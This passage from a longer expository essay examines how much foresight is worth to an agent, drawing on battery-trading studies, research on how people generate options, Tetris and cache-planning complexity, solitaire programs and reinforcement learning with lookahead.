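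### What forecasts earn in practice

These ratios describe problems built to make foresight as valuable as possible. Battery trading lets researchers measure its value in a real business. The owner of a large battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Researchers can later calculate what the battery would have earned if its owner had known every price in advance, and compare this with what a program earns using forecasts. Once the prices are known, a computer can quickly find the best schedule, so the difficulty of planning doesn't limit the value of foresight as it does in solitaire.

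Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, compared perfect foresight with forecasting in an Indian electricity market where traders commit a day ahead. They simulated a battery that takes about four hours to charge, scheduled in 15-minute intervals. Over 1,158 days between July 2023 and August 2026, perfect foresight would have earned 6.67 million rupees a year. A program that used the average of three statistical forecasts earned about 96% of this, and one that assumed each day's prices would match the previous day's earned 94%.

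The results were similar when Mukherjee and Panda changed the battery's size, efficiency and running costs. Across eight designs, a battery run on the average of the three forecasts earned 94% to 97% of what it would have earned with perfect foresight. On 53 further days in September and October 2026, when prices were at their legal maximum 62% of the time, it earned 97%.

The battery does well without foresight because its owner mainly needs to know which hours will be cheap and which expensive, and yesterday's prices are a good guide to that. If a forecast is too high by the same amount all day, the best schedule hardly changes, because the error raises the expected buying and selling prices equally. The error matters only because the battery loses some of the energy it stores.

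Mukherjee and Panda divide the missing 4% into a part that no forecast could recover and a part that a better forecasting method could. The best possible planner without foresight would therefore lose less than 4%. But their battery has to end each day empty, even with perfect foresight, so an owner who could see several days ahead and store energy overnight might earn more.

Foresight is worth somewhat more in a faster market. *The Value of Battery Energy Storage in the Continuous Intraday Market* (Hornek, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulates battery trading in Germany, where traders can buy and sell electricity until shortly before delivery. The trading program revised its plans every five minutes, and its forecast for electricity due within five hours was only the average price of the last four trades. The table gives the 2023 results for batteries that each store one megawatt-hour but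 charge at different speeds.

| Time to charge | Profit with forecasts | Profit with perfect foresight | Share earned with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €146,237 | €164,400 | 89% |
| 2 hours | €91,644 | €100,000 | 92% |
| 3 hours | €67,997 | €73,823 | 92% |
| 4 hours | €54,466 | €58,606 | 93% |
| 5 hours | €44,991 | €48,206 | 93% |

The fastest battery has the most to gain from foresight, probably because it can profit from brief price differences that are hard to predict. The table understates what a battery could earn with complete knowledge of future prices, because the program plans at each moment with a single price for each delivery period. Even with perfect foresight, the program is given the prices of the next trades but not how prices will move over the following hours.

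Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026), in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, illustrate the value of foresight with a small example. A battery can trade electricity for four different hours, in two rounds. A program that uses only present prices buys for the second hour at €27 and sells for the fourth at €63. In the next round it makes another euro by switching the sale to the third hour, for a total of €37. A program with a decent forecast waits for a better price for the third hour and sells at €66, earning €39. A program with perfect foresight does the same, but also buys electricity for the first hour at €30 and resells it at €31, for a total of €40, so the forecast captures two of the three euros that foresight could add.

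On real German data from 2023 and 2024, Hirsch and colleagues found that forecasts raised profits, compared with a program that looks only at present prices, by 13% to 42% for batteries that take four hours to charge and by 1% to 27% for those that take two. For batteries that take one hour, forecasts lowered profits. The forecasting program treated its forecasts as if they were real offers, and when they were wrong, it sometimes had to make expensive corrections. Because the program wasn't an ideal planner, this result doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free information can't hurt a lone planner.

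Rough price forecasts can capture most of the value of perfect ones. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) reports a test that added random errors to perfect forecasts. Errors of 10% reduced a month's revenue by only about 1%, errors of 50% reduced it by 20%, and errors of 100% reduced it by 69%.

### What makes foresight valuable

Batteries are an easy case for ordinary planning. Prices follow a daily pattern, and a bad trade costs money but doesn't stop the battery from trading the next day. In India, the legal price cap also rules out the rare, enormous prices that would make foresight most valuable. The results would probably differ in a market where a battery made most of its money in a few unpredictable hours a year.

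Merlis and colleagues identify two other conditions that limit the value of foresight. First, if an agent's actions don't affect which state it will be in next, seeing the present rewards can multiply its total reward by at most A, the number of actions, and seeing further ahead adds nothing. Second, if the best action yields on average at most C times as much reward as the worst wherever there are rewards to collect, seeing the present rewards can multiply the total by at most A × C, however long the task lasts. With three actions and C = 2, the limit is 6, compared with 60 in the 20-step example above.

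Foresight is worth most when the stakes are concentrated in a few rare events, the agent has to prepare before there is any sign of them, and mistakes can't be undone. For example, a villager living near a fault line can't reasonably leave home every day in case of an earthquake, and once the ground shakes it is too late to leave. Foresight is worth much less to a commuter choosing between two routes to work. Knowing the traffic in advance might save ten minutes, but habit and a look at the road already provide most of the benefit, and the commuter can choose again tomorrow.

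## What good is foresight for plans the agent never thinks of?

The gambler, the skier and the battery owner all know their options from the start. In most other situations, people have to come up with their own options, and even perfect foresight shows them the consequences of only the plans they ask about.

### The best of *n* ideas

Suppose the values of an agent's plans are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of plans are worth between −1 and 1, one in 44 is worth more than 2, and one in 741 is worth more than 3. An agent that thinks of n plans, foresees their results and picks the best gets the largest of n draws. The table shows how much better this is, on average, than a randomly chosen plan. The last two columns show what happens when the plans resemble one another and when a few plans are worth far more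 than the rest.

| Plans named | Independent plans | Similar plans | Plans with rare big winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 54.1 |

Foresight is worth nothing to an agent with only one plan, as it was for the fair organiser without a hall. The first few extra plans add a lot to its value, and later ones add less and less. The height of the tallest person in a group follows the same pattern as the group grows. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of ten men will be about 186 cm on average, and the tallest of a thousand only about 198 cm.

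The value of the best plan grows slowly with the number of plans because very good plans are rare. The chance that a single plan is worth more than x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The best of n plans should be near the level that only about one plan in n exceeds. Setting n × e^(−x²/2) equal to 1 gives x = √(2 ln n). This formula gives values that are a little too high (3.72 for a thousand plans), but its curve has the right shape. An agent with 100 plans would need about two million to do twice as well.

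An ordinary planner that couldn't tell the plans apart would average 0, so foresight would add the full amount in the table. Most planners have at least rough estimates. If those estimates also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true values, a planner that chooses the plan with the highest estimate averages 80% of what it would get with foresight. With ten independent plans, that is 1.23 instead of 1.54. With 23 plans, the ordinary planner averages slightly more than an agent with perfect foresight but only ten plans.

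Plans often resemble one another, so if one fails, the others probably will too. The "similar plans" column assumes a correlation of 0.75 between the values of any two plans, which halves the gains. A thousand such plans are worth slightly less than twelve independent ones. In general, a correlation of r multiplies the gains by √(1 − r), because whatever the plans have in common affects all their values equally and so doesn't help the agent choose between them.

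Thinking of more plans helps much more when a few plans are worth far more than the rest, as is often true of business ideas. In the last column, every plan is worth at least 1 and the chance that a plan is worth more than x is 1/x², so the average plan is worth 2. The value of the best plan grows roughly as √n, so naming a hundred times as many plans makes the best one about ten times as valuable.

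All these figures assume that any plan might occur to the agent. If a particular plan has a 1% chance of occurring to it on each attempt, the agent has a 63% chance of thinking of it within a hundred attempts. If the agent would never think of the plan, the chance is zero however long it tries.

Researchers have measured this limit in language models. They have a model write many answers to a problem and count the problem as solved if any answer passes a perfect check, which amounts to giving the model foresight over its own answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) used this method to compare models before and after training that rewards correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. In one mathematics test with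 128 attempts, the original model solved about 9% more of the problems. The training had made good answers more frequent but had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. However, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that longer training produced a model that could solve some problems the original failed on however often it tried.

### How many good ideas people miss

Psychologists know less about how people come up with options than about how they choose between them, partly because experiments often give participants the options, as Johnson and Raab (2003) point out in *Take The First*. Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, spent six years studying what happens before the choice. He summarises the results in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983).

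His best-known problem was the shortage of parking on his own campus. Students played representatives on the parking committee and wrote down every action they could think of, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the ideas, grouped them into broad strategies and variations, and had other people rate them. The typical student listed about 11 ideas, of which two or three scored more than 45 points out of 100. The pooled list contained 25 ideas above that score, and it would have grown if more students had taken part. A second problem, finding housing for a penniless Canadian friend, gave similar results.

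About 63% of the students thought of a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. That idea was rated 77.5. Only 7% thought of the top-rated idea, which was to improve the campus trolley and bus services. If the ratings were correct and each student could have foreseen exactly how their own ideas would work out, the 7% would have chosen the best plan. Everyone else would have chosen a plan rated at most 77.5, or at most 60 if they had thought of neither idea.

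Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the missing ideas. In a follow-up, the researchers paid one group up to a dollar for each good idea and another group 50 cents for each idea of any kind. The students paid for quantity did somewhat better, but all the groups came up with only two or three good ideas. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published this work as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

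The students also didn't realise how much they had missed. When the researchers asked how many good ideas remained, they typically said about three, but there were more than twenty. Gettys's explanation is that people judge how complete their list is by searching the same memory that has just failed to supply the missing ideas. This could make foresight less useful in practice, because someone who can foresee the results of any plan will soon stop looking for new plans to check if they think their list is nearly complete.

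More time didn't help much either. When students returned to a problem after a week, most of their new ideas were minor variations on the old ones, so the "similar plans" column probably fits them better than the column for independent plans. Pooling the ideas of people who had worked separately was more effective. If each student has a 7% chance of thinking of the best plan, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of ten will. Discussion can remove this advantage. In one experiment, pairs who worked together did no better than people working alone, and worse than pairs whose separate lists the researchers combined.

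Some people miss far fewer ideas. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, tested graduate psychology students on a problem in their own field and on one where their expertise helped little. The students did very well on both, and the best nearly matched the pooled list. They also scored about twice as high as undergraduates on a test of naming unusual uses for ordinary objects.

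An agent could reason very well and still think of few options, because the two abilities seem to be partly separate. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave 141 students six minutes on each of three problems: city-centre parking, raising money for a children's charity, and saving energy at home. Tests of memory, reasoning and mental control together explained at most about 5% of the differences in how many options students listed. The number of uses they could think of for objects such as a brick explained a further 14% to 19%, even after the researchers allowed for verbal fluency and knowledge of the problem. University students probably vary less in reasoning ability than the general population, so the study may understate how much reasoning matters.

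### Why first ideas are often good

Studies of sport and chess are more encouraging. Johnson and Raab showed handball players scenes from matches and asked what the player with the ball could do. The first options that players named tended to be better than later ones, and players who considered more options made worse and less consistent choices. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced people under time pressure do well to "take the first", which means naming a few options and usually choosing the first. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, found the same pattern in 73 children aged 6 to 13 in a similar football task. Del Missier and colleagues report that *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) also found that experienced players tend to think of their better moves first,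 though they miss some good moves.

First ideas may be especially good only when they come from experts. In an earlier experiment with 34 chess players, many of them very strong, the first moves players thought of were on average better than the second, and the second better than the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players and four positions. The players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four minutes to pick the best. Their first moves weren't significantly better than their later ones, and they stuck with the first only 37% of the time. They found the move that experts considered best in 7% of cases under time pressure and 13% without it.

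*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear and colleagues, 2020) suggests why first ideas work well in familiar situations. When people were asked for the first number that came to mind for various everyday quantities, their answers tended to combine what they thought was usual with what they thought was ideal. If plans come to mind in the same way, people will quickly think of plans that are common and well regarded, but rarely of a good plan that nobody around them has tried.

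The findings from chess and handball are compatible with those from the parking problem. Someone's first idea can be good, and better than their second, while twenty other good ideas never occur to them. Del Missier and colleagues found both effects in the same people. Students who listed more options had a better best option, but their options were worse on average.

The falling average matters to someone who can't tell which option is best. A handball player with a second to decide may pick a worse option from a longer list, and would do better to stop after the first. An agent with foresight always picks the best option on its list, so the only harm from bad ideas is the time spent checking them. This removes much of the reason to go with one's first idea.

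But foresight adds little when the agent's later ideas are usually worse than its first. In the bell-curve model, if the second plan is on average one standard deviation worse than the first, thinking of it raises the expected result by only 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 when both plans are equally good on average. An expert in a familiar situation may therefore gain little from foreseeing the results of several plans, because the first is usually the best. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem has more to gain, but only if they can come up with a varied list of plans.

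A decent first idea can also stop people from looking for a better one, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes an experiment in which chess players saw a familiar-looking move when a better one was available. Both experts and novices found it harder to reject the familiar move when it was merely inferior than when it was a blunder. Several players wrongly believed that the inferior move led to checkmate, and foresight would have corrected them. Others chose it because they thought it would improve their position. Foreseeing a comfortable position would have given them no obvious reason to keep looking, because seeing where one move leads does not show how much better another could be.

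### Valuing an option one has not conceived

The formula for the value of perfect information takes the agent's list of plans as given. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) develops a theory of how an agent's beliefs change when that list grows.

In their theory, the agent constructs the possible states of the world from the plans and consequences it knows about. Each state specifies the consequence of every plan. Suppose a doctor knows of two medicines, each of which will either succeed or fail. There are four states: both succeed, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If the doctor learns of a third medicine, each state splits into two, one where the new medicine succeeds and one where it fails, which makes eight states. If the doctor instead discovers a new consequence, such as a side effect, each of the two medicines has three possible results, which makes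 nine states. In general, n plans with m possible consequences give m<sup>n</sup> states.

Before hearing of the third medicine, the doctor couldn't have calculated its expected value, because none of the four states included its result. The doctor would have learned only whether each of the two known medicines worked, even from a perfect forecast of the true state.

Karni and Vierø propose that when people become aware of something new, they keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities they already knew about. If the doctor thought it twice as likely that both medicines would succeed as that neither would, the doctor would still think so after learning of the third medicine. But the old probabilities don't show how likely the third medicine is to work. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that the rule doesn't fully determine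 the new probabilities and propose a further assumption to narrow them down.

People often know that they may be missing something. Karni and Vierø (2014) allow for this in *Awareness of Unawareness* by adding a consequence called "none of the above", which stands for anything the agent hasn't imagined. The agent can give this consequence a low value if the unknown frightens it, or a high value if the unknown excites it. A doctor who fears unforeseen side effects might prefer an old medicine to a new one that performs better in tests. Foresight would remove that fear by showing the side effects of both medicines.

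The same approach doesn't extend easily to unknown plans, and Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new actions to future work. The doctor has to judge how bad a medicine's unknown side effects might be because it can still be prescribed, but no doctor can prescribe a medicine they don't know about.

An agent can estimate the value of looking for another plan. In the bell-curve model, an eleventh plan raises the expected result from 1.54 to 1.59, so the agent should look for one if the loss from searching is less than 0.05. This estimate relies on past ideas being a good guide to future ones, and on the agent having a realistic sense of how much it has missed, which Gettys's students lacked.

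### Can foresight suggest new plans?

So far, the agent has learned the results of a fixed list of plans. But a result can be surprising enough to suggest a new plan. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who set out for India knowing that he might sink, turn back or arrive, but who couldn't have considered the discovery of a new continent. If he had foreseen the results of his voyage before leaving, he would have learned that the continent existed, and could then have thought of exploring it or sailing around it. Foresight would have given him these ideas only because he had already thought of sailing west.

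Foresight can also reveal a connection that nobody understands. When the French were trying to build the Panama Canal, doctors there stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. A doctor with foresight of consequences could have compared what would happen with and without the bowls, and seen that fewer patients would fall ill if they were removed. The doctor wouldn't have needed to know anything about mosquitoes. But a hospital has hundreds of routines, and the doctor would have had to think of changing this one.

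Experiments from Gettys's laboratory suggest that surprises widen people's thinking slightly. In one, participants guessed what an unknown place might be from a few clues: people spend little time there, it has unusual smells, and it opens only in business hours. Some participants first saw a suggestion, such as a bakery or a dump. Their guesses covered more kinds of place if the suggestion fitted an interpretation that people seldom thought of unprompted, but hardly changed if it fitted a common one.

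Two other experiments are less encouraging. When Gettys and his colleagues gave people a general strategy for solving a shortage, they could usually work out specific ways to apply it. People given a specific example rarely recognised the general strategy behind it, so they missed related ideas. Foresight of consequences provides specific results, which people may find hard to generalise from. In the other experiment, participants read about a young man who had inherited a car dealership and explained how it might succeed or fail. Those who had explained the result by his personality kept returning to his personality when they imagined other futures, and tended to neglect the economy. Someone who foresees one striking result might similarly fixate on its causes.

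An ordinary forecast can be a better source of ideas than foresight, because making the forecast requires some understanding of the causes. In the notes on planning discussed earlier, lydianottingham argues that anyone who understands an event well enough to predict it confidently should also know how to change it. A reader replied that we can predict the sunrise but can't stop it. The argument is more convincing for things that people can influence. A transport planner who predicts next year's parking shortage from student numbers, bus timetables and permit prices already has three things to try changing, which simply foreseeing the shortage would not provide.

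The most direct way to get new plans from foresight is to foresee other people's plans. A student who could read next year's report from the parking committee would learn every idea in it, including any the student would never have thought of. This works only if someone else will have the idea and the student thinks to look for the report.

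## Does knowing the future tell an agent what to do?

An agent that has thought of every plan open to it and knows everything that will happen still has to work out which plan is best. A one-line rule is enough for some problems, but for others every known method may have to search through an astronomical number of plans.

### A problem that foresight makes easy

A computer keeps the data it is using in a small, fast memory called a cache. When it needs an item that isn't there, it has to fetch that item from slower storage, and if the cache is full, it has to drop something to make room. Fetching is slow, so the computer should choose what to drop so as to minimize fetches.

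If the computer knows the order in which it will need items, it should always drop the one it will need furthest in the future. László Belady, a computer scientist at IBM, published this rule in 1966. Real computers rarely know what they will need, so they often drop the item they have gone longest without using.

Suppose the cache holds three items, and the computer needs A, B, C, D, A, B, E, A and B, in that order. Under either rule, the computer first fetches A, B and C, which fills the cache. The table shows what happens next.

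| Item needed | Belady's rule | Drop the longest unused |
|---|---|---|
| D | Fetch D, drop C | Fetch D, drop A |
| A | Already there | Fetch A, drop B |
| B | Already there | Fetch B, drop C |
| E | Fetch E, drop D | Fetch E, drop D |
| A | Already there | Already there |
| B | Already there | Already there |

Belady's rule takes five fetches, and the other rule takes seven. No method could take fewer than five, because the list contains five different items.

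Belady's rule gives the fewest possible fetches for any list. Suppose a plan drops A when C is the item the computer will need last, and a changed plan drops C instead. When the computer next needs A, the original plan has to fetch it and the changed plan doesn't. The changed plan can use the saved fetch to bring back C, if the original plan still has it, and from then on the two caches are the same. The change therefore never adds a fetch, and a series of such changes turns any plan into Belady's.

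With three items to choose from at each fetch, a list that requires a thousand fetches allows about 10<sup>477</sup> plans. The problem is still easy, because the computer can make each decision by comparing three dates instead of searching through the plans. But if the items differ in size, so that dropping one large item makes room for several small ones, finding the best plan is NP-hard even for a computer that knows the whole list.

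### A problem that stays hard

In the computer game Tetris, the player turns and slides pieces made of four squares as they fall one at a time onto a board, and any full row disappears. Players can usually see only the present piece and the next one. Demaine, Hohenberger and Liben-Nowell (2008), in *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate*, studied a version in which the player knows the whole sequence of pieces from the start. They proved that clearing as many rows as possible is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. The same is true of placing as many pieces as possible before losing. The result holds even if the player can move each piece as often as they like before it drops, so the difficulty doesn't come from slow reflexes.

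The proof relies on 3-Partition, a puzzle in which a list of numbers must be divided into groups of three with equal totals. For example, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 divide into 6 + 6 + 8 and 6 + 7 + 7. There are only ten ways to divide six numbers into two groups of three, but about 10<sup>18</sup> ways to divide thirty numbers into ten groups. The puzzle is NP-complete, so no one knows a fast method that works for every long list.

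Demaine and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a game of Tetris:

- The game starts with a partly filled board that has one deep bucket for each group.
- Each number becomes a run of pieces, which is longer for larger numbers. A player who splits a run between two buckets can no longer clear the board.
- A "lock" at the right-hand edge stops any row from disappearing until the last few pieces arrive.
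- Those pieces clear the whole board only if the player has filled every bucket to exactly the same height, which means that the numbers in each bucket have the same total.

A fast method for this kind of Tetris would therefore also solve 3-Partition quickly. A player who knows every piece in advance is like someone who has read all the numbers in a 3-Partition puzzle but still has to solve it.

Foreseeing consequences wouldn't necessarily help much more. The player could ask whether a particular way of placing the pieces would clear the board and get a true answer. But trying every grouping of thirty numbers would take about 38,000 years at a million questions a second. Better methods can solve a puzzle of that size quickly, but every known method becomes impractically slow on some longer lists.

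Even an approximate solution can be hard to compute. Demaine and colleagues proved that, for a sequence of p pieces, it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of p<sup>1−ε</sup> of the best possible, for any positive ε. When ε is one half, the factor is √p. Roughly speaking, a fast method for sequences of 10,000 pieces couldn't guarantee even a hundredth of the rows that perfect play would clear.

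Tetris is harder than managing a cache partly because each placement changes where all the later pieces can go. A computer that drops the wrong item from its cache can correct the mistake with one extra fetch, but a Tetris player may not discover until the end that the buckets don't match. No simple comparison shows which of two placements is better, because that depends on where the player puts the later pieces.

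### Seeing and searching in solitaire

Thoughtful solitaire, the version of Klondike in which all the cards are visible, lets us measure how much of an agent's success comes from seeing the future and how much from searching for a plan. A mathematician won 36.6% of his games, and Yan and colleagues' best program won 70.2%. Blake and Gent found that 81.945% of deals can be won.

In all three cases the player turns over cards from the pile three at a time, but the rules for moving cards differ slightly. The mathematician and Yan's program had to move all the face-up cards in a stack together, while Blake and Gent also allowed a player to move some of them and leave the rest. The looser rule makes more deals winnable, so subtracting 36.6 from 81.9 overstates how many winnable games the mathematician lost. In a related game called Canfield, Blake and Gent found that about 3.7% of deals can be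 won only by moving part of a stack. If the same is true of Klondike, he lost about 42 winnable games in every hundred instead of 45. He must have lost at least 25 or so, since the low end of the margin of error for Yan's program is a win rate of about 62% under the mathematician's rules.

The number of cards the player turns over at once makes a bigger difference. If players turn over one card at a time, they can reach every card in the pile, and 90.48% of deals are winnable. A program by Milas that can't see the hidden cards won 63.2% of these easier games, but only 40.4% when it had to turn over three at a time. Comparing its 63.2% with the mathematician's 36.6% would therefore make hidden cards look like less of a handicap than they are. All the figures below are for three cards.

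The cleanest way to separate the effect of knowing the cards from the effect of searching through moves is to run the same program with and without that knowledge. *Klondike strategies using Monte Carlo techniques* (Donkersteeg, 2010) makes roughly this comparison. The program tries each legal move by playing many random games from that point, then makes the move with the best result. In one version, the face-down cards stay where the dealer put them, so the simulated games use the real cards. Donkersteeg regards this as equivalent to playing with all the cards visible. In the other version, the program reshuffles the face-down cards after every move, so the simulations can't reveal where they will be.

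| | Cards hidden | Cards visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Moves chosen by simulation | 16.9% | 43.2% |

Seeing the cards makes almost no difference to a player who moves at random. Searching without seeing them adds 5.5 percentage points. Doing both adds 31.8 points, about 26 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 26 points can't be credited to seeing or searching alone, because they appear only when the player does both.

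The split looks different for stronger programs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a program that sees all the cards and plays by the same rules as Milas's program.

| | Rule of thumb only | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Cards hidden (Milas) | 9.9% | 40.4% |
| Cards visible (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 16.2% | 82.2% |

The long searches took an average of 47 minutes per game with the cards hidden and 32 minutes with them visible, though the second program ran on computers from 2007. The best and worst results differ by 72.4 points. Seeing the cards alone accounts for 6.3 points, searching alone accounts for 30.5, and the other 35.6 require both. This is only a rough estimate because the two programs use different rules of thumb.

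So seeing the cards adds about 6 percentage points to the win rate of a program that hardly searches, and about 40 to that of one that searches for half an hour or more. For an agent that reasons perfectly, it adds at most about 38 points. Such an agent would win 81.9% of games with the cards visible. With them hidden, it would win at least as many as the best existing program, Milas's, which won 44.4% in its best run. Nobody knows how much better perfect play with hidden cards would be, so the value of foresight to a perfect reasoner could be well below 38 points.

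An agent can also search more effectively by describing the problem better. Turning over the pile is a move in Klondike, and a program can waste a lot of time considering when to do it. Bjarnason and colleagues let their program treat every card it could reach by turning over the pile as playable at once. With one round of rollouts, it won 61.0% of games in 0.74 seconds each, while Yan's program, which had the same foresight, won 31.2% in 0.67 seconds. Looser rules, faster computers and different rules of thumb probably explain part of the improvement.

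### When seeing further makes the best plan harder to find

A solitaire player who sees all the cards knows everything from the start. Foresight may also reach only a short way ahead and move forward with the agent, as it does for a driver with a live traffic app. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, studied an extreme version in which the agent sees, before each action, exactly where every sequence of up to ℓ actions would lead. After it acts, its view moves forward one step. It knows only the probabilities of what lies beyond that view.

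The setting is a Markov decision process in which later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. An agent is patient when γ is close to 1 and cares mostly about immediate rewards when γ is close to 0.

An agent without lookahead can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Pla and colleagues proved that this still holds with one step of lookahead. With two or more steps, finding the best policy is NP-hard.

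An agent that sees two steps ahead can easily list its options. With three actions, there are only nine two-step sequences, and the agent knows where each one ends. The hard part is judging how good each end point is, because that depends on what the agent will be able to foresee when it gets there.

With one step of lookahead, the agent can calculate the value of being in a room. Suppose the room has three doors, each independently having an equal chance of leading somewhere worth 10 or somewhere worth 4. When the agent enters, it will see where all three doors lead and choose the best. It will get 10 unless all three lead somewhere worth 4, which happens one time in eight, so being in the room is worth 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 4 = 9.25.

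The same method works on a larger scale. The agent ranks every pairing of an action with a place it could lead to, and calculates the chance that each is the best one available. With ten actions and ten places, there are ten billion possible views but only 100 pairings to rank. The values of the places depend on one another, but linear programming, a standard technique, can solve for all of them together.

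This works because the agent uses up all its foresight with each step, so every place has a single value. An agent that sees two steps ahead still has some foresight left after it moves, so the value of a place then depends on what the agent already knows about the next step. There are far too many possibilities to list. With ten places and three actions, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible tables of where each action leads from each place, and 10<sup>60</sup> pairs of such tables.

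There is a shortcut for one step of lookahead, but Pla and colleagues showed that there is no fast one for two steps unless P = NP. They did so by constructing a problem in which an agent stands in a lobby next to a room with 20 doors. Behind each door is a box, drawn at random from 100 kinds. From the lobby, two steps of lookahead show the agent which kind of box is behind each door, but not how much money is inside. It knows only the odds for each kind. If the agent enters the room, it sees how much money is in each box and can take the one with the most. If it stays in the lobby, a new selection of boxes replaces the old one.

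A patient agent should wait for an excellent selection, so it needs to know how good the selections can get. It can't work this out by scoring the boxes one at a time. Suppose there are only two doors. Some boxes always contain 50, and others contain 100 with a probability of 40% and are otherwise empty, so they average 40. Two safe boxes are worth 50 together, but a safe box and a risky one are worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, even though the risky box has the lower average.

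The value of a box therefore depends on which others come with it. With 20 doors and 100 kinds of box, there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> selections without repeats. Mehta and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the best selection is NP-hard. Pla and colleagues used that result to prove that planning with two steps of lookahead is also NP-hard. The agent in the lobby can see exactly what is on offer but may not be able to work out whether to accept it.

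The agent can still plan efficiently by ignoring the second step and acting as if it saw only one step ahead, but it may not be able to get the full benefit of seeing further.

### Settling for a nearly perfect plan

The original proof applies only to very patient agents. An impatient agent would accept a decent selection of boxes instead of waiting for the best one, so it wouldn't need to know which selection was best. Pla and colleagues suggested that the problem might become easy for agents with a discount factor γ below 0.5.

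Knowing the future doesn't tell an agent what to do. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, a follow-up paper published in September 2026, shows that exact planning with two or more steps of lookahead is NP-hard for every fixed rational discount factor γ. The new proof adds a reward for staying in the lobby that exactly makes up for the delay. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the agent is trying to get a value of more than 80, waiting gives it 40 now, and a value of 80 one step later is worth another 40, so it loses nothing by waiting.

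The same paper shows that an agent can find a nearly perfect plan efficiently. The agent first draws a random sample of tables showing where each action might lead from each place. It then calculates the value of every situation as if these were the only tables it would ever see. At each step of the real task, it combines these values with what it foresees. For any fixed depth of lookahead, the computing time is polynomial, and with high probability the plan is as close to the best one as the agent requires.

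The lookahead depth has to be fixed because computation grows exponentially with it. With S states, N sampled tables and ℓ steps of lookahead, the simplified world has S × N<sup>ℓ</sup> situations. Pla and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wind farm that uses a battery to cover shortfalls in production, with 2,100 states and eight sampled tables. Three steps of lookahead give about 1.1 million situations, which a computer can handle easily, but ten steps would give more than two trillion.

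The theory requires far more than eight tables. For a problem the size of the wind farm, with γ = 0.95 and two steps of lookahead, it takes roughly 600 billion to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the largest conceivable total reward. With only eight, the method still did substantially better than the existing ones. One existing method commits to a whole block of actions before looking ahead again, so it doesn't use what it could have foreseen along the way. Another looks ahead again after every step but ignores everything beyond the end of its forecast. An agent with limited lookahead should avoid both mistakes by taking one step at a time and estimating how good its position will be when the forecast ends.

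### What hardness means in practice

Even when a problem is NP-hard, most of the cases an agent meets may be easy. Klondike is NP-complete when generalised to packs of any size, according to a 2009 proof by Longpré and McKenzie that Milas cites. Yet the most successful version of the program that Bjarnason and colleagues tested won 58% of deals in under a second each, and 81% in about a minute or less. It averaged 26 seconds on the games it won and nearly three hours on those it lost. If it had given up after a minute, it would have lost only two more games in every hundred.

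The proof for Tetris likewise uses boards that Demaine and colleagues designed to be difficult, so it has little bearing on an ordinary game that starts with an empty board. A player with a good rule of thumb who can see the next ten pieces could probably do very well, even though no fast method can guarantee a good result on every board.

A problem can also be easy in theory but impossible in practice. If the size of the Tetris board is fixed, a simple method finds the best play in polynomial time by keeping track of every possible arrangement of filled squares. But the usual board, 20 squares high and 10 wide, could have up to 2<sup>200</sup> arrangements, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, which is more than any computer could store.

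An agent can sometimes avoid the hard part of a problem by leaving itself some slack. Suppose a removal firm knows the weight of every crate it must carry tomorrow, and the crates would fit into ten vans if loaded in exactly the right way. Finding that way could be as hard as 3-Partition. The firm could instead take the crates from heaviest to lightest and put each into the first van that can still carry it. Mathematicians have proved that this rule never needs more than twelve vans when ten would be enough. The firm might pay for two extra vans, but it can finish planning in minutes.

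## How do slow thinking and deadlines reduce the value of foresight?

The removal firm that uses twelve vans instead of ten gives up some money to finish planning sooner. An agent with foresight faces the same trade-off, because asking what each plan would lead to and comparing the answers takes time that usually has other uses.

Yan and colleagues' solitaire program won a much larger share of its games with its longest search than with its rule of thumb alone. But the rule of thumb wins about 22,000 games an hour, while the longest search wins one every two and a half hours, so a player who wants to win as many games as possible in a day would do better with the rule of thumb.

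### When more thinking pays

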